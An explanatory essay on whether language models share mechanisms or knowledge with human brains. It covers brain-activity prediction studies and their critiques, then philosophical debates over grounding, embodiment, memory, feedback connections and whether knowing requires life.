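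### How a brain-prediction study works

People read or listen to sentences while researchers record their brain activity. An fMRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, while electrodes on the surface of the brain pick up electrical signals directly. The researchers also run the sentences through a language model and save its vectors from one layer. For each voxel or electrode, they fit a formula that predicts activity as a weighted sum of the vector's entries:

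predicted activity = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the entries for one sentence, 1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL. The researchers choose b and the weights to match the activity recorded for most of the sentences. With 1,600 weights and a few hundred sentences, the formula could match those sentences almost perfectly even if the vectors had nothing to do with the brain. So the researchers score it on sentences they left out:

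score = 1 − (formula's average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 10 and the formula gives 9.7, the score is 0.03.

No formula can reach a score of 1, because a person's brain activity differs each time they read the same sentence. Researchers estimate the highest possible score, called the noise ceiling, from how well repeated recordings agree or how well one person's recordings predict another's. If the ceiling were 0.10, a score of 0.03 would be 30 per cent of the ceiling.

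### The early results

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 XL scored highest and reached the noise ceiling in one of the sets. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain may also be organised to predict the next word. Models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer design is itself brain-like.

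In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used electrodes to record brain activity in people listening to a story. They argued that brains and models share principles such as predicting the next word. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) compared many models with brain recordings from 102 people who read 400 separate sentences. Models that were better at predicting words from their context also tended to match the brain recordings better.

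### How much simple features explain

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. In the main set, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the researchers kept one scan for each sentence. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random into those used for fitting and those used for testing. But brain activity changes slowly, so scans from the same passage tend to be alike. A formula fitted to the scan for a passage's second sentence can therefore predict the scan for the third well without any information about what the third sentence says.

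To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used only which passage each scan came from and which scans were close together in time, with no information about the words. When they shuffled the sentences, this predictor scored higher than GPT-2 XL. When they kept whole passages together instead, GPT-2 XL scored about 0.03 in one experiment and 0.04 in the other, before any adjustment for noise. In another dataset, where people listened to stories, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance.

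They then tested how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success simpler features could account for.

| Features in the simpler predictor | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| The same, plus which sense of each word is meant | 86% | 93% |
| The same, plus the sentence's grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

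Length and position alone accounted for 98 per cent of the random-weight model's success in the first experiment and all of it in the second. Nobody thinks a model with random weights knows anything about Texas, so its high scores should already have been a reason not to treat such scores as evidence of knowledge.

The fixed vectors carry information about meaning, since related words have similar vectors. But Feghhi and colleagues added up the vectors of the words in each sentence, and the total doesn't depend on word order. "Austin is south of Dallas" and "Dallas is south of Austin" have the same total and the same length, though only one is true. A predictor that gives the same result for both sentences therefore accounts for at least four-fifths of GPT-2 XL's success, so that success is poor evidence that the model and the brain have any facts in common.

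The reanalysis covers small sets of recordings, and Feghhi and colleagues say that complex features may matter more with many hours of data from each person. Their later, larger study, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), reaches similar conclusions. Position and the rate at which words arrive predicted brain activity about as well as trained models did. But Hadidi and colleagues note that many other studies avoid these problems.

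The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase made the same point more forcefully in his review (*Open reviews*, 2025) of an earlier version. He called the correction "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. Goldstein's team, which included Nastase, and Caucheteux's team, for example, had kept neighbouring recordings together. Nastase also pointed out that the link between predicting words and predicting brain activity, which disappears in Schrimpf's recordings, remains in Caucheteux and King's much larger group.

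### The newest results

It now seems fairly clear that language models can predict some brain activity, but the reason is much less clear. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (May 2026) found that models predicted activity across much of the brain while people listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French. But how well each layer predicted this activity had little to do with how surprising the words were or how far the layer had compressed the information. This counts against the idea that models match brains because both predict or compress language. The researchers conclude that the match is more robust than people had thought but less informative about shared computation.

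Antonello and Huth offered another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024). A model that learns to predict words may discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and the brain may represent the same features for reasons other than predicting words.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia 2026) applied stricter tests to existing brain recordings. A model's vectors had to beat scrambled versions of themselves, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain regions, predict particular signals worse when Jia removed the relevant component, and match brain recordings nearly as well as the recordings match each other. In 146 final comparisons, no model passed any of these tests. Jia doesn't claim that models can never match brains. The tests may also be too strict for some of the data, since in one of the three main sets of recordings,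 people's brains failed the regional-pattern test when Jia compared them with each other.

### Why good prediction does not show the same mechanism

In 2023 Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin set out a logical problem with concluding that a model works as the brain does because its activity predicts the brain's. If a model works as the brain does, its activity should predict the brain's, but the converse may be false. A pendulum clock predicts a quartz watch almost perfectly, although one contains a swinging weight and the other a vibrating crystal. In a brain-prediction study, the model and the person receive the same sentences, so any activity in the two that tracks those sentences will tend to match.

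The point applies to behaviour too. One study found that models produce more tokens on problems that take people longer. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object to concluding from this that models reason as people do. Many different methods take more steps on harder problems, so the correlation does little to show which one a model uses.

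Accurate prediction of brain activity can still count in favour of a shared mechanism if rival mechanisms would have predicted it worse. The evidence is more convincing when researchers change something and observe the effect. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Merlin and Toneva trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting text. These models did worse than comparable ones on a set of more than 200 language tasks. So whatever lets a model predict brain activity seems to be useful for language, but brains and models could use it in different ways.

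Even a shared mechanism for language might have little to do with knowledge. Many of these studies, including the main analyses by Schrimpf's and Feghhi's teams, look at the language network, a set of brain regions that respond strongly to sentences. When a stroke badly damages these regions, a person may be almost unable to understand or produce language. Yet some of these patients can still add and subtract, solve logic problems and find their way around, as Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley described in a 2016 review. Much of what people know must therefore depend on other parts of the brain, and a model could closely resemble the language network without having any of that knowledge.

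The way models develop gives a similar hint. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, a report on research from 2025, says that models come to match the language network fairly early in training, and that their abilities then keep improving while the match does not. If a model learns many of its facts in that later period, it learns them without becoming more like the language network.

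### The octopus

Critics can accept all of this and still say that the differences between brains and models matter more than the similarities. The difference they cite most often is that people have contact with the world, while a language model has only text.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for this in 2020 with a story about an octopus, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it knows no English and has never seen the islands. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. They may believe they are still talking to each other, but the octopus has no idea that "coconut" stands for something that grows on the trees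 above it.

The argument behind the story is roughly this:

1. To learn what words mean, one has to learn how they relate to something other than words. (For Bender and Koller, this is what speakers intend to communicate.)
2. The octopus receives only the words, and so does a language model in pretraining.
3. Nobody can learn how words relate to other things from the words alone.
4. Therefore, neither the octopus nor the model learns what the words mean.

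Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be exposed when someone asked it a question about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, so they strengthen the story by supposing that the islanders never notice the change. The octopus still seems not to mean anything, so the argument no longer depends on any failure in its behavior.

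Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem in 1990 about a learner who has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner looks up one unknown word and finds only more unknown words.

### Coelho Mollo and Millière's reply

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that text can connect a model to the world. They first separate five things that people call "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with "dog" |
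|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The word and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations from the senses or movement | The word and a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The ways two speakers use a word | Two people checking that they mean the same dog |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | The word and an entry in a database |

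Only referential grounding connects the words in the learner's dictionary to the things they refer to. The other kinds mostly connect one representation with another and leave open how any of them, even a mental image, relates to actual dogs.

Philosophers have long tried to explain how a brain state can be about something in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from this work. The state must carry information about the thing, and it must have the function of carrying that information, because evolution or learning favoured it for doing so. For example, some cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because detecting edges is useful. Beckmann and Queloz used the same idea of function to argue that the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge can misrepresent.

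A language model can meet the condition about information indirectly. People see dogs and write about them, and their texts shape the model's weights. Many human thoughts also depend on such chains. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have read or heard about it.

The condition about function is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that training can still favour internal states because of the information they carry about the world.

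The stronger one concerns preference training. Suppose people compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. Training then strengthens the internal states that help the model answer accurately. Since accuracy depends on how the world is, these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. The model doesn't have to be right every time, because a state with this function can fail to perform it.

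Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that pretraining may sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its vectors came to represent which squares held the current player's pieces, which held the opponent's and which were empty. When researchers altered the vectors so that an opponent's piece counted as the player's own, the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Training favoured keeping track of the board because this is more efficient than memorising every sequence of moves. They accept that most text has no such strict rules and expect this to happen only in limited areas.

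If they are right, the third premise of the octopus argument is false in at least some cases. The octopus is also a poor guide to today's assistants because, unlike them, it is never rewarded for saying true things.

A weakness of the argument from preference training is that the people who compare answers can choose only what they believe is accurate. If most of them thought that Houston was the capital of Texas, training would favour "Houston". A critic could therefore say that the model's states have the function of tracking what the raters think. This problem is smaller when training uses results that can be checked, such as whether a computer program runs.

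Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a different objection. If a model were already so good after pretraining that preference training left every weight unchanged, a copy that had been through preference training would be identical to one that hadn't. Only the first would be grounded by that training, which Søgaard thinks is absurd. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that history can make such a difference. They say a model whose random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained model would mean nothing by its words.

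This is less strange for knowledge than for meaning. If a blow to the head left a man believing that Austin is the capital of Texas, most philosophers would say he was right by luck. A neighbour who learned it at school could be in the same brain state and know it. But Søgaard's example is harder to accept, because the extra training in it changes nothing.

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models know anything. They think that having states about the world is at most one step towards knowledge. Cells that represent edges, for example, don't know about edges. Their reply removes an objection, but a critic can still argue that knowledge requires more than having such states.

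Pictures help less with grounding than one might expect. The program CLIP learned to match photographs with captions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it is grounded, because its training favoured whatever helped with the matching and set no further standard of truth. People also know many facts about things they can't perceive, as when a woman blind from birth knows that ripe tomatoes are red.

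Cameras and tools matter more for facts about the present, such as whether a parcel is on someone's doorstep this morning, because they can give a model information that no training text contains. They add little to the information it already has about the capital of Texas.

### A body

A body lets an animal act and see the results, which is one of the best ways to learn about causes. A body also seems necessary for some know-how, such as how to ride a bicycle. But a man who has never been able to move his arms or legs can know that Austin is the capital of Texas, and he can know a lot of physics. He still has sensations and can affect what other people do, so his case shows only that knowing such facts doesn't require much physical action.

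Attaching a language model to a body doesn't automatically change what the model knows. In a system called SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into simple steps and other software moves the robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the robot's successes and failures never alter the language model, so it learns nothing from having a body. But in a later post for the Brains Blog, they mention Google's Gemini Robotics, where training links what the system sees and does to whether the action succeeds. Internal states can then persist because they help the robot do things such as pick up a cup. A critic who thinks that knowledge comes from acting has a much weaker case against such a system than against a chatbot.

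Some of what people learn through their bodies may also be available in text. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found two main themes in the parts of people's brain responses that language models predict badly: social and emotional matters, and physical common sense. Further training GPT-2 XL on text alone about these themes improved its predictions of brain responses.

### Continuous learning

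People keep learning, but a language model's weights stay the same after training. This might matter because people who know things can normally update their beliefs when the world changes.

But people can keep knowledge after losing most of their ability to add to it. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing parts of his brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards he could hold a conversation but formed hardly any lasting new memories of facts or events. He still remembered much of what he had learned before the operation, and nobody concluded that he no longer knew it. His memory was like a language model's in some ways.

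Some assistants now save notes between conversations. Whether answering from these notes counts as knowing depends on how we treat external records. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Many philosophers say instead that he only knew where to find the address. This dispute arises even though Otto's brain is still learning a little, so a model's fixed weights are not the main problem.

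### Feedback connections

Brain regions that process a signal later send many connections back to regions that processed it earlier. In a transformer, the calculation for each token runs through the layers in only one direction. Feedback might matter to knowledge because it lets a system check a first guess against the evidence and revise it.

People seem to recognise some things too quickly for much feedback to occur. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues briefly showed people photographs and asked whether each contained an animal. Within about 150 milliseconds, brain activity differed between photographs with an animal and those without one. Many researchers think that this first response depends mostly on signals travelling forwards. If so, a person could know that a picture contained a dog before feedback had much effect, although some feedback could still have occurred.

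Language models also have a kind of loop, because each token they produce becomes part of the next input. Current models often write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and a later step can correct an earlier one. But each token passes on little information. A token chosen from 100,000 carries at most as much as about 17 yes-or-no answers, whereas the vector in the last layer contains thousands of numbers. This may limit how well a model can check its own work, but it isn't an obvious obstacle to knowing a simple fact. Feedback alone is also not enough for knowledge, since even a thermostat responds to the warmth it has caused.

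### Living tissue

Living things have to maintain themselves, and an animal that forgets where to find water may die. A critic could argue that only something with such needs can know anything, because being right makes no difference to a system without them. Training changes a model's weights when it makes mistakes, but the model is not alive and cannot die from them. Goddu, Noë and Thompson's view of language models as tools is close to this objection.

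No human case can properly test whether knowledge requires life, because everyone who knows anything is alive. A deaf woman with a cochlear implant can know that her phone is ringing. Electronics carry the signal to her nerves, but her living brain does the rest of the processing. The fact that all undisputed knowers are alive is weak evidence that knowledge requires life, because they all contain DNA too, and hardly anyone would conclude that knowing the capital of Texas requires DNA.

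Philosophers imagine surgeons replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to signals, and change with experience, exactly as the neurons did. She would still give the same answers to questions about Texas, for example, and for much the same reasons. A critic who thinks she would gradually stop knowing those answers has to explain what she had lost. The critic might reply that no electronic part could do everything a neuron does. That may be true, but the objection would then be about what the parts can do, and a nonliving part that did all of that would meet it.

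This example is less of a problem for the appeal to needs, because the woman still has to eat and can still be harmed. But that appeal is an objection to any system with nothing to gain or lose, whether or not it is electronic. It would count equally against a cluster of living neurons in a dish that someone had trained to signal "Austin", if nothing depended on whether they got it right.
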